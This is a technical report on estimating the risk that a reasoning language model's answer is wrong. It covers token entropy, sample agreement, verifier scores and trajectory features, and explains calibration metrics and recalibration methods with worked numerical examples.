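# Estimating the Risk That a Language Model's Reasoning Is Wrong: Token Entropy, Sample Agreement, Verifier Scores and Trajectory Features

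## What a failure-risk estimate is and what it predicts

A failure-risk estimate is the estimated probability that a language model's answer to a question is wrong. It matters most for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The full text of one attempt, up to its final answer, is called a trace. Reasoning models solve hard problems in mathematics and science, but their wrong answers are written as fluently as their right ones, so a reader who cannot check an answer has little evidence of whether it is correct.

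Researchers therefore look for signals, which are measurements that help predict whether an answer is right. A signal discriminates if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. It is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are right, so that, for example, about 80% of answers given 80% are right. A signal can discriminate without being calibrated, but a probability of failure needs both properties. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. It comes largely from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on benchmark questions with known correct answers.

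Papers in this field use "confidence" for the probabilities of at least four different events. The differences are easiest to see once you know how a model generates a reasoning trace.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes the question and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the network again. A trace of ten thousand tokens takes ten thousand draws, and each draw changes the probabilities for all the later ones.

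Temperature controls how random the draws are. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. A second setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

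The right sampling settings differ from model to model. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) used the developers' recommended settings for three open-weight models. For gpt-oss-20b, both temperature and top-p were 1.0. Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B ran at a lower temperature of 0.6, with top-p set to 0.95. A low temperature makes repeated attempts more alike whether or not they are right, so agreement figures from different settings are hard to compare.

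Sampling is the main reason the same question can yield different answers. One early sampled token can lead the model to a different method or a different reading of the question, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. Fixing the random seed does not fully remove the variation on a hosted model. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes repeatable output as only a best effort.

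### The signals, what they cost and what access they need

Four families of signal recur in the literature, along with a fifth that is simpler than any of them.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. Agreement is the share of independently sampled attempts that reach the most common answer. A verifier is a model that scores whether a solution is correct, and a process reward model is a verifier that scores each intermediate step. Trajectory features describe how a reasoning trace develops, such as its length, how its uncertainty changes, or changes in the provisional answer. The provisional answer is the one the model gives when someone interrupts its reasoning. Verbalized confidence is the probability the model states when asked how sure it is.

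| Signal | Extra computation | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | Almost none; it comes with the trace | Token probabilities |
| Agreement | A full trace for every further attempt | Final answers |
| Verifier score | A run of a second model | Text of the solution, or of the whole trace for step scores |
| Trajectory features | Little for length; a short extra generation for each provisional answer | Full trace; for some features also token probabilities or hidden states |
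| Verbalized confidence | A few more tokens | Final answer and the stated number |

Hidden states are the vectors that the network computes internally at each token. In practice, a developer can get them only by running the model.

Methods for estimating failure risk vary widely in how many tokens they use. Del and colleagues allowed each attempt up to 60,000 tokens, so eight attempts at a single question could take 480,000, while verbalized confidence adds very few tokens to a single attempt.

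Papers usually call a method white-box if it uses the model's token probabilities or internals, and black-box if it uses only text. Some black-box methods still need the model's complete reasoning trace, which several leading providers do not release. For example, *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens in a trace at which two models' predictions strongly diverge. When the generating model's probabilities are unavailable, the method runs two outside models over the complete trace instead.

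### What the leading closed models expose

OpenAI gives developers very little information about its current reasoning models' output beyond the text itself. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities (token probabilities in logarithmic form) from any request that does not set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but the probabilities are then for an answer written without reasoning rather than for the reasoning trace this report is about. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restriction for Astra at its release on 3 September. The 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 mentions neither sampling settings nor log probabilities, so the rule for the newest models is less certain.

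Even when OpenAI's interface returns log probabilities, it gives them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so users can only approximate entropy over the whole vocabulary. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested older models reported getting log probabilities with reasoning switched off, but on several models, requesting two or more alternatives per position caused a server error.

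Anthropic imposes different restrictions. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the sampling parameters for Claude Fable 5.2, and the guide's list of baseline settings has no option for log probabilities. Developers also cannot prefill the model's reply, meaning supply its first words for the model to continue, which rules out a convenient way of forcing a provisional answer. Anthropic returns a summary of the reasoning, never the raw trace, and for many models it returns no reasoning text by default.

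Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later found that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A reply in the thread said the omission was intended for the 3.X series, but the thread doesn't establish whether later models will support log probabilities.

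A developer building on these systems can still repeat a question and compare the answers, but only at the temperature the provider has fixed. The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, or use a separate verifier to score the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. But they can't compute token entropy over the reasoning on the OpenAI and Gemini 3.X models just described, or most trajectory features on any model that hides its raw trace. This limits what they can learn from the research, because many of the results come from models that expose both token probabilities and the full reasoning trace.

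### Four events that share the name "confidence"

A straight fence is 60 metres long and has a post every 5 metres, including one at each end. How many posts are there? The answer is 13, because dividing 60 by 5 gives 12 gaps and 12 gaps need 13 posts, though 12 is a tempting wrong answer.

Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that a model does the division correctly every time. In 60% of its traces it then writes "12 gaps", and 90% of those traces end in 13. In the other 40% it writes "12 posts", and only 15% of those recover. Overall it answers 13 in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60% of attempts and, let us say, 12 in the rest. This one model and this one question produce four quite different probabilities:

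| Event | Situation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This answer is right | A finished trace whose answer is 12, judged without the answer key | 0.30 |
| The majority answer is right | Five attempts | 0.68 |
| Continuing would end in a right answer | A trace that has just reached "12 gaps" | 0.90 |
| Stopping now would lose a right answer | The same point in the same trace | 0.18 |

**This answer is right.** The first row gives 12 some probability of being right, even though it is wrong, because the estimate depends on what the estimator can see. Suppose that across many questions, 30% of finished traces like this one (a single division, no check) have right answers. An estimator that cannot tell those traces apart is calibrated if it gives each of them, including this one, a probability of 0.30. Li and colleagues likewise define their target as the probability that the answer is right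 given the question, the reasoning and the answer. They distinguish this from uncertainty about the question before any particular trace exists, which researchers often estimate by sampling many answers. On the fence problem, that uncertainty is the 60–40 split, and it is the same whichever trace the user receives.

**The majority answer is right.** If each attempt independently gives the right answer, 13, with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives 12, the majority answer is right with probability 0.68 for five attempts and 0.85 for 25. If each attempt is right with probability only 0.4, the majority answer is right with probability 0.32 for five attempts and 0.15 for 25. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, that additional sampling can reduce random variation without removing an error that the attempts share.

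The scores that Del and colleagues study predict this event. They take the majority answer and average verbalized confidence only over the attempts that gave it. With one attempt, this event is the same as the first one, but with eight attempts it may concern a different answer. The event being predicted can therefore differ between one attempt and eight, as well as the quality of the prediction.

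**An estimate can predict whether continuing from an unfinished trace would end in a right answer.** Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, call the probability of this the success probability. They measure it by cutting a trace off after some step, having the model complete it many times from that point, and counting the share of completions that end correctly. The outcome is still random at that point because the model has not yet sampled the remaining tokens. In the fence example, the success probability is 0.60 after the division, then rises to 0.90 or drops to 0.15 depending on a single word.

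The chance of success also depends on which model continues the trace. A stronger model might recover from "12 posts" far more often than 15% of the time. Park and colleagues point out that a process reward model receives no information about which model will finish the trace, and they give this as one reason such scores are often too high when read as success probabilities.

**Stopping now would lose an answer that full reasoning gets right.** This happens when the model's provisional answer is wrong but its finished trace would have been right. If the model is made to answer just after "12 gaps", it might give the correct answer, 13, in 80% of cases and 12 in the other 20%. Full reasoning is right in 90% of cases. If the provisional and final answers are independent given the text so far, stopping loses a right answer with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. It also keeps a right answer that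 further reasoning would have made wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Accuracy therefore falls by only 10 points, to 80%, rather than by 18.

The lost-answer risk can be low even when the failure risk is 100%. Suppose the provisional answer after "12 posts" is always 12, which is wrong. Stopping there loses a right answer in only 15% of cases, because in the other 85% the full trace would also have ended in 12.

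### What the estimate is for

An estimate of failure risk is useful when it changes what a system does next, and its common uses require predicting different events. Li and colleagues mention two uses, abstaining from answering and passing the case to a human reviewer. Both decisions depend on whether the answer the system is about to send is right, which is the first event if the system sends a single answer and the second if it sends a majority vote.

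Drawing more samples is worthwhile only if it makes the majority answer more likely to be right, and a low score for the current answer does not show that it will. With the 60–40 split in favor of the right answer, going from five attempts to 25 raises the majority's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, from 68.3% to 84.6%. With the split reversed, the same increase in attempts lowers accuracy by the same amount. A system that measures only disagreement among its attempts may be unable to distinguish these two cases.

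The decision to stop early and save computation depends on the lost-answer risk, while the decision to abandon a trace and start again depends on the success probability. After "12 posts", continuing succeeds 15% of the time and a fresh attempt succeeds 60% of the time, so starting over is better if the token budget allows it. Park and colleagues list backtracking among the uses of a calibrated score, along with saying "I don't know" and adjusting the amount of computation to the question.

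Some of these decisions need only a ranking. To pick the best of several finished solutions, a system can take the highest score, whatever its scale. To decide whether a case needs review, it needs a score that matches the actual probability of failure. Suppose that abstaining has a loss of 1, a wrong answer has a loss of 10, and sending the case to a reviewer who is always right has a loss of 2. If the system must choose between answering and review, it should send the case to review whenever the failure risk exceeds 2/10, or 0.2. A score that ranks every answer perfectly but gives 0.1 where the true risk is 0.3 will cause the system to answer cases it should have sent to review.

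## How calibration is measured and corrected

Let S be a score between 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 if the event it predicts happens and 0 if it does not. The score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p.

A score S is calibrated if, among answers scored p, the share that are right is p. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this definition for image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It also applies to a single answer, a majority vote or an unfinished trace, provided that the outcome Y records the event being predicted. Failure risk is 1 − S, so it is calibrated exactly when S is.

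Nobody can check this condition directly on a finite dataset, because few answers share the same score. Researchers instead use several approximations, which measure different things.

Suppose a system scores 100 answers. It gives 60 a score of 0.9, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.5, and 24 of those are right. The table compares these scores with two alternatives. One gives every answer 0.72, the overall accuracy. The other keeps the two groups but replaces their scores with their observed accuracies, 0.8 and 0.6.

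| Metric | What it measures | Scores 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.72 for every answer | Scores 0.8 and 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between stated probability and observed accuracy | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | Average squared distance between probability and outcome | 0.202 | 0.2016 | 0.192 |
| AUROC | How often a right answer outscores a wrong one | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
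| Error rate at 60% coverage | Errors that remain if the system answers only the 60 questions with the highest scores | 20% | 28% | 20% |

Lower is better in every row except AUROC.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins of similar score and plots each bin's accuracy against its average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Of the two points in the example, the one with a score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 lies below the diagonal, which means the system is overconfident there. The system is underconfident at the other point, which lies above the diagonal with a score of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.6.

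The diagram shows where the errors are and their direction, but Guo and colleagues point out that it does not show how many answers each bin contains. A point far from the diagonal may come from three answers or three hundred. Error bars help, and *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration in deep learning, mentions Calzone, a recent software package that draws them.

ECE reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average score in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here that gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10. Maximum calibration error takes the largest gap instead. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst bin may matter more than the typical one.

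A score can have a low ECE without being useful. The constant score of 0.72 has an ECE of zero, yet it gives no reason to trust one answer more than another. Park and colleagues criticize binned metrics in general on these grounds, since a predictor that always returns the dataset's average accuracy puts every answer in one bin and gets a perfect result.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced it when meteorologists had trouble agreeing on what made a forecast good. In the example, the 48 right answers scored 0.9 add 0.01 each, the 12 wrong answers scored 0.9 add 0.81 each, and the 40 answers scored 0.5 add 0.25 each. The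 total is 20.2, or 0.202 per answer.

Squaring the difference has a useful consequence. If an answer is right with true probability t and the system states q, the expected Brier score is

t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q² = t(1 − t) + (q − t)².

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals t. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating its honest estimate. Statisticians call such a score proper. ECE is not proper, since a system can often lower its ECE by stating the average instead of informative scores.

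Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and here it is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's score and its accuracy, 0.0100 in the example. Despite the name, a lower reliability value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which is 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.72)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.72)² = 0.0096. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0100 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.2020.

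This explains why the original scores do slightly worse than a constant forecast. Separating better answers from worse ones lowers their Brier score by 0.0096, but miscalibration raises it by 0.0100. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to get the same numbers. Reliability is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus that of the corrected ones (0.202 − 0.192), and resolution is the score of the constant forecast minus that of the corrected ones (0.2016 − 0.192).

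*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scores in general. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is another proper score. It averages −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. Log loss is 0.604 for the original scores, 0.593 for the constant and 0.569 for the corrected scores, which is the same order as under the Brier score. But log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong answer with a score of 0.999 adds 6.9 to the log loss total but only about 1 to the Brier total.

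Brier scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the uncertainty term changes with accuracy. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy yields a Brier score of 0.0475 if the model gets 95% of questions right, and 0.25 if it gets half right. A Brier score of 0.10 would be poor in the first case and very good in the second.

### AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 48 × 16 = 768 pairs, and the two tie in 960. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62. The constant score ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

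AUROC is suitable for signals that are not probabilities, and Del and colleagues chose it over ECE and the Brier score for that reason. Verbalized confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement among a few attempts can take only a few values.

AUROC normally pools answers to many different questions, so a score can get a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Such a score is useful for deciding which questions to send to a reviewer, but it may not help in choosing between two attempts at the same question, because both would get the same score.

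### Accuracy against coverage

A system can abstain when its score for a question is too low. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, answering everything gives 100% coverage and a 28% error rate. Answering only the questions scored 0.9 gives 60% coverage and a 20% error rate. If every question gets the same score, the system can only abstain at random, so the expected error rate stays at 28%.

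A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes the tradeoff. If the system breaks ties at random, the area is about 0.22 in the example and 0.28 for the constant score. Even a perfect ranking has an area of about 0.04, because at full coverage the system must answer the questions it gets wrong. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, therefore report how far the area exceeds that of a perfect ranking.

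The curve can reveal problems that AUROC misses. In the example, no threshold gets the error rate below 20% unless the system abstains on everything. A different score for the same 100 answers might rank 17 of the correct ones above the other 83 answers, which all get the same value. Its AUROC would also be about 0.62, but a system using it could answer 17% of the questions without error. A user who can tolerate at most 5% errors could use only the second score.

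Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor in real models. For target error rates from 5% to 30%, they used a calibration set (labeled questions separate from the test set) to choose the threshold that let the model answer the most questions within the target, then measured the error rate on test questions. Their target calibration error is the average absolute difference between the target and measured error rates. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, scores based only on entropy could not bring the error rate down to 15% or less at any useful coverage. At strict targets, the measured error rates were well above the target.

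One cause was that the model gave some wrong answers consistently. The researchers illustrated this by testing Qwen3 4B on trivia questions and measuring semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. Many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them, although the AUROC was 0.844. These results come from short factual questions and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how often this happens in long mathematical reasoning. Even when a threshold meets its target on the calibration set, it can miss it on new questions by chance, so a guarantee requires a further safety margin.

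### Ranking and calibration in the same evaluation

The choice of metric can decide which uncertainty method looks best. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods using seven metrics. Some of its results show how much the metrics can disagree when Qwen3-1.7B writes out its reasoning before answering grade-school math problems from GSM8K. All figures are percentages.

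| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean token entropy | 4.0 | 19.4 | 65.7 | 20.5 |
| Probability of the whole sequence | 69.4 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 17.8 |
| BSDetector | 14.1 | 13.3 | 92.7 | 7.9 |

BSDetector compares several sampled answers and asks the model to judge its own answer. Token entropy scores much better than BSDetector on ECE but worse on every other metric in the table.

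Token entropy's Brier score of 19.4% helps explain this. Other figures in the same evaluation imply that the model got about 70% of the questions right, so giving every answer a probability of 0.70 would have had a Brier score of about 21%, which is only a little worse. Token entropy's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on average, but they did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

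The probability of the whole sequence has a very high ECE because it is the product of many token probabilities, so it can be tiny even for a right answer. It still ranks answers slightly better than token entropy does. Correcting the scale can fix the tiny values, but that alone would not make token entropy rank answers as well as BSDetector does.

The ECE of a raw signal like entropy also depends on how researchers convert the signal to a number between 0 and 1. A different conversion could change the ECE a lot without changing the AUROC.

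### Why a measured calibration error can be wrong

Measured ECE can be too low because errors inside a bin cancel. If all 100 answers in the worked example go into a single bin, the average score is 0.74 and the accuracy is 0.72, so the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.02 because underconfidence in the answers scored 0.5 offsets most of the overconfidence in those scored 0.9. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the error, and that it can make an error of 0.49 look like zero. In the paper's test of an image classifier, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

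With little data, chance raises the measured expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives each of 60 answers a probability close to 0.5 of being right, and the answers are split into six bins of ten. Each bin should contain about five right answers, but the count differs from five by 1.23 on average. ECE uses absolute gaps, so a bin with too many right answers cannot offset a bin with too few. The predictor's ECE therefore averages about 0.12, although its true calibration error is zero. With 600 answers in the same six bins, it averages about 0.04.

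More bins therefore reduce the first problem and worsen the second. Bin placement also matters. The usual choice is 15 bins of equal width, but if most scores are near 1, the top bin holds most of the answers, leaving very few for the others. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated scores with known true calibration error, using distributions fitted to real image classifiers. Bins with equal numbers of answers consistently gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

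This bias can lead researchers to choose the wrong correction. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared which of three corrections would be selected using each metric and using a reference estimate of the true error. Standard ECE led to the same choice as the reference for three of the ten classifiers, and the metric they developed did so for seven. Their metric uses bins of equal size and adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

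Another remedy is to subtract the error that chance is expected to add. Kumar and colleagues analyzed an estimator from meteorology that does this for the squared calibration error. For a bin of m answers with accuracy a, it subtracts a(1 − a)/(m − 1) from the squared gap. In the worked example, this reduces the squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0059, and its square root from 0.10 to about 0.077. In the 60-question example, the subtraction cancels the bias on average, though the estimate for any one test can be above or below zero.

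Smooth estimators don't use bins. A kernel estimator, for example, compares each score with a weighted average of the outcomes at nearby scores. The analyst must still choose how near those scores should be, and this choice is arbitrary, like the choice of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that the kernel estimator they tested had the least bias when the scores were perfectly calibrated, but far more bias than the other methods on realistic, miscalibrated scores.

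None of these methods can compensate for a small test set. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, tests with fewer than 500 samples reliably detected only calibration errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples. Many hard reasoning benchmarks are much smaller. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has 198 questions, and Del and colleagues' set from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, has 60. Sampling ten answers to each of those 60 questions does not give 600 independent tests, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

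AUROC is also noisy on small sets. For a single stated confidence, Del and colleagues report a spread of ±7.6 points on the AIME questions, compared with ±1.0 on 1,351 other mathematics questions. They calculated the spread by redrawing the model's attempts at the same questions, so it doesn't include uncertainty about how the method would do on new questions.

Murphy's terms have the same weaknesses. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that computing them requires binned forecasts and gives biased estimates. The overall Brier score needs no bins, which is a good reason to report it alongside ECE. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports both for image classifiers, along with log loss and reliability diagrams, to check that its findings do not depend on the choice of ECE.

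### The standard corrections

A correction, or recalibration, replaces each score with a better-calibrated one without changing the model. Developers fit it on a calibration set and should test it on different questions. Four methods are standard, and the worked example shows how they differ.

| Method | What it fits | Result for scores 0.9 and 0.5 | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | One number | 0.8 and 0.5 | Cannot move a score of 0.5 |
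| Platt scaling | A slope and an offset | 0.8 and 0.6 | Fits only one family of smooth curves |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls | 0.8 and 0.6 | Can overfit a small calibration set |
| Histogram binning | One accuracy for each bin | 0.8 and 0.6 | Needs many answers in every bin |

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the sampling temperature, but applies it to the score after the model has answered. For a single score, it divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant T. A T above 1 moves scores toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away. In the example, log loss is lowest at a T of about 1.58, which turns 0.9 into 0.8. No T can change a score of 0.5, because its log-odds are zero, so an ECE of 0.04 remains. The method works when a system is overconfident on both sides of 0.5 or underconfident on both.

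Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds an offset, so it can also correct a system whose scores are all too high or all too low. Here, a slope of about 0.45 and an offset of about 0.41 correct both groups. Two parameters are always enough for two distinct scores, but they may not fit the true relationship when there are many.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. It finds the step function that best fits the outcomes under that assumption, merging neighboring scores where the data violate it. Histogram binning drops this assumption and replaces every score in a bin with the bin's accuracy. These two methods can fit more shapes, but they need more data.

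Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the simplest method, often worked best. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%, histogram binning to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. A version of Platt scaling with thousands of parameters overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.5%. These results are for image classifiers and do not carry over to every score used with reasoning models. Park and colleagues found temperature scaling inadequate for process reward models.

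Kumar and colleagues add that such figures understate the calibration error of temperature and Platt scaling, because both methods produce a continuous range of scores and binning hides part of their error. They propose fitting a smooth curve, sorting its outputs into bins, and replacing each output with its bin's average. On CIFAR-10, a similar image set with ten categories, this gave a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning, with 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins per category.

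The corrected Brier score of 0.192 in the worked example is slightly optimistic because the same 100 answers were used to fit and test the correction. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* identifies this bias in the usual decomposition of the score. If the true accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6, and a developer estimates them from 60 and 40 answers respectively, the expected Brier score on new answers is about 0.196. The improvement over the original 0.202 is then about 0.006 rather than 0.010.

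### Why these corrections do not improve ranking

AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher score. A correction that always maps higher scores to higher scores keeps every pair in the same order, so it cannot change the AUROC. Temperature scaling of a single score and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both corrections of this kind. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but it can create ties, which may change the AUROC slightly. Histogram binning can reverse pairs if a higher bin has a lower accuracy than a lower one.

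Temperature scaling can change the ranking of answers when developers apply it to a whole set of probabilities and then use the largest one as the score. Suppose one answer has option probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has one of 0.48 and four of 0.13 each. The first has the higher maximum, but at a temperature of 0.5 the maximums become about 0.51 and 0.77, and the order reverses. This happens because each scaled maximum depends on the probabilities of the other options as well as the largest.

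Using Murphy's terms, Zhu and Ebert write in their guide to forecast verification that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Better resolution requires information that the score does not already contain.

Such information can reveal calibration errors within subgroups. Suppose the 60 answers in the higher group consist of 30 on algebra, with 27 right, and 30 on geometry, with 21 right. The corrected score of 0.8 matches the accuracy of the whole group, so the overall ECE is still zero, but the score is 10 points too low for algebra and 10 points too high for geometry. Calculating ECE separately for each subject reveals these gaps, although with only 30 answers per subject, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 6 points.

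If the difference is real, separate corrections would give algebra 0.9 and geometry 0.7 and leave the lower group at 0.6. The Brier score would then fall from 0.192 to 0.186, and the AUROC would rise from 0.62 to 0.66. The ranking would improve because the correction would use the question's subject as well as the original score.

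## Token entropy and other signals from token probabilities

Signals built from token probabilities take little compute, but they measure how predictable the next token is rather than whether the final answer is right. A trace can contain thousands of tokens, and much of the research is about which tokens to count and how to combine their values.

### Measures for a single token

In the fence problem, a model that had just written "12" continued with "gaps" in 60% of traces and "posts" in the other 40%. The table compares this choice with a routine one where the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. It assumes that the vocabulary has only two tokens and that the model writes the more likely one each time. The token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on are listed from highest to lowest, V is the size of the vocabulary, and logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats.

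| Measure | Formula | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy | −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | 0.673 | 0.098 |
| Log-probability | ln of the written token's probability | −0.511 | −0.020 |
| Margin | ln p₁ − ln p₂ | 0.405 | 3.892 |
| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ ln(V pⱼ) | 0.020 | 1.273 |
| Top-k token confidence | −(1/k) Σ ln pⱼ over the k likeliest tokens | 0.714 | 1.966 |

*HE-SNR* (2026) notes that entropy cannot exceed ln k when only k tokens are possible. An entropy of 0.673 is therefore close to the two-token maximum of 0.693. Log-probability depends on which token the model writes. If it writes "posts", the log-probability is −0.916 instead of −0.511, but the entropy is the same.

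*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) defines self-certainty as the divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's distribution over the next token. This measure gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary. Top-k token confidence gives equal weight to only the k most likely tokens, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns against confusing token confidence with the log-probability of the token the model wrote. With k = 20, reducing the probability of one of those tokens from one in a million to one in a billion raises token confidence by 0.35 but barely changes the entropy.

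### Entropy from the top k tokens

When an interface returns only the k most likely tokens, users can rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, as *HALT* (2026) does, or sum the entropy terms without rescaling, which gives a result no higher than the true entropy. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) bounds the missing part by assuming that the leftover probability is spread evenly. A leftover probability of 0.01 would add at most 0.16 nats if it covered 100,000 tokens, and 0.08 nats if it covered 30.

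Computing entropy from only the most probable tokens usually loses little. *HALT* reports that the top 20 tokens hold 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models, and *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 and exact entropy. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), even the top 10 tokens gave almost exactly the same ranking as the full vocabulary.

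The entropy level still depends on k. *Think Just Enough* (2025) tested gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond with k from 5 to 20. Over that range, mean entropy rose from 0.685 to 0.884 bits for right answers and from 0.763 to 1.001 bits for wrong ones. Right answers at k = 20 therefore had higher mean entropy than wrong answers at k = 5, so a threshold chosen at one k cannot be reused at another.

### Why averages hide the tokens that matter

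The simplest score for a whole trace is the mean of its token values. For log-probability, this mean is the log of the sequence's probability divided by the number of tokens, so the score doesn't fall just because the trace is long.

Routine tokens mostly determine the mean entropy of a long trace. Suppose a trace has 999 routine tokens with an entropy of 0.098 each and one choice between "gaps" and "posts" with an entropy of 0.673. The mean is 0.0986, while it would be 0.0980 if every token were routine. Yet the chance of a right answer is 90% after one of those two words and 15% after the other.

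*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this dilution in small models answering GPQA Diamond questions. Removing the answer token from a 602-token chain changed the chain's average entropy by only 0.0005 nats, although the entropy at that token differed from the average by 0.1695 nats. Bahuguna concluded that the chain average mostly measures fluency.

High entropy can also reflect a choice of wording. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", the entropy is 0.693, slightly higher than for "gaps" or "posts", but the choice may not affect the answer. The formula uses only the probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a choice of wording from a choice that changes the answer.

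Some methods instead score only selected tokens. For example, *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) takes the highest entropy among the numbers that the model computes. Others score the answer tokens or the least confident stretch of the trace, or count the tokens that meet some criterion.

### Why reasoning makes the answer tokens look certain

Scoring only the answer tokens avoids dilution, but by the time a model writes them, its reasoning has usually determined what they will be. In the fence problem, once the trace has concluded "12 posts", the model will almost certainly give "12" a high probability as the answer, even if the trace is wrong.

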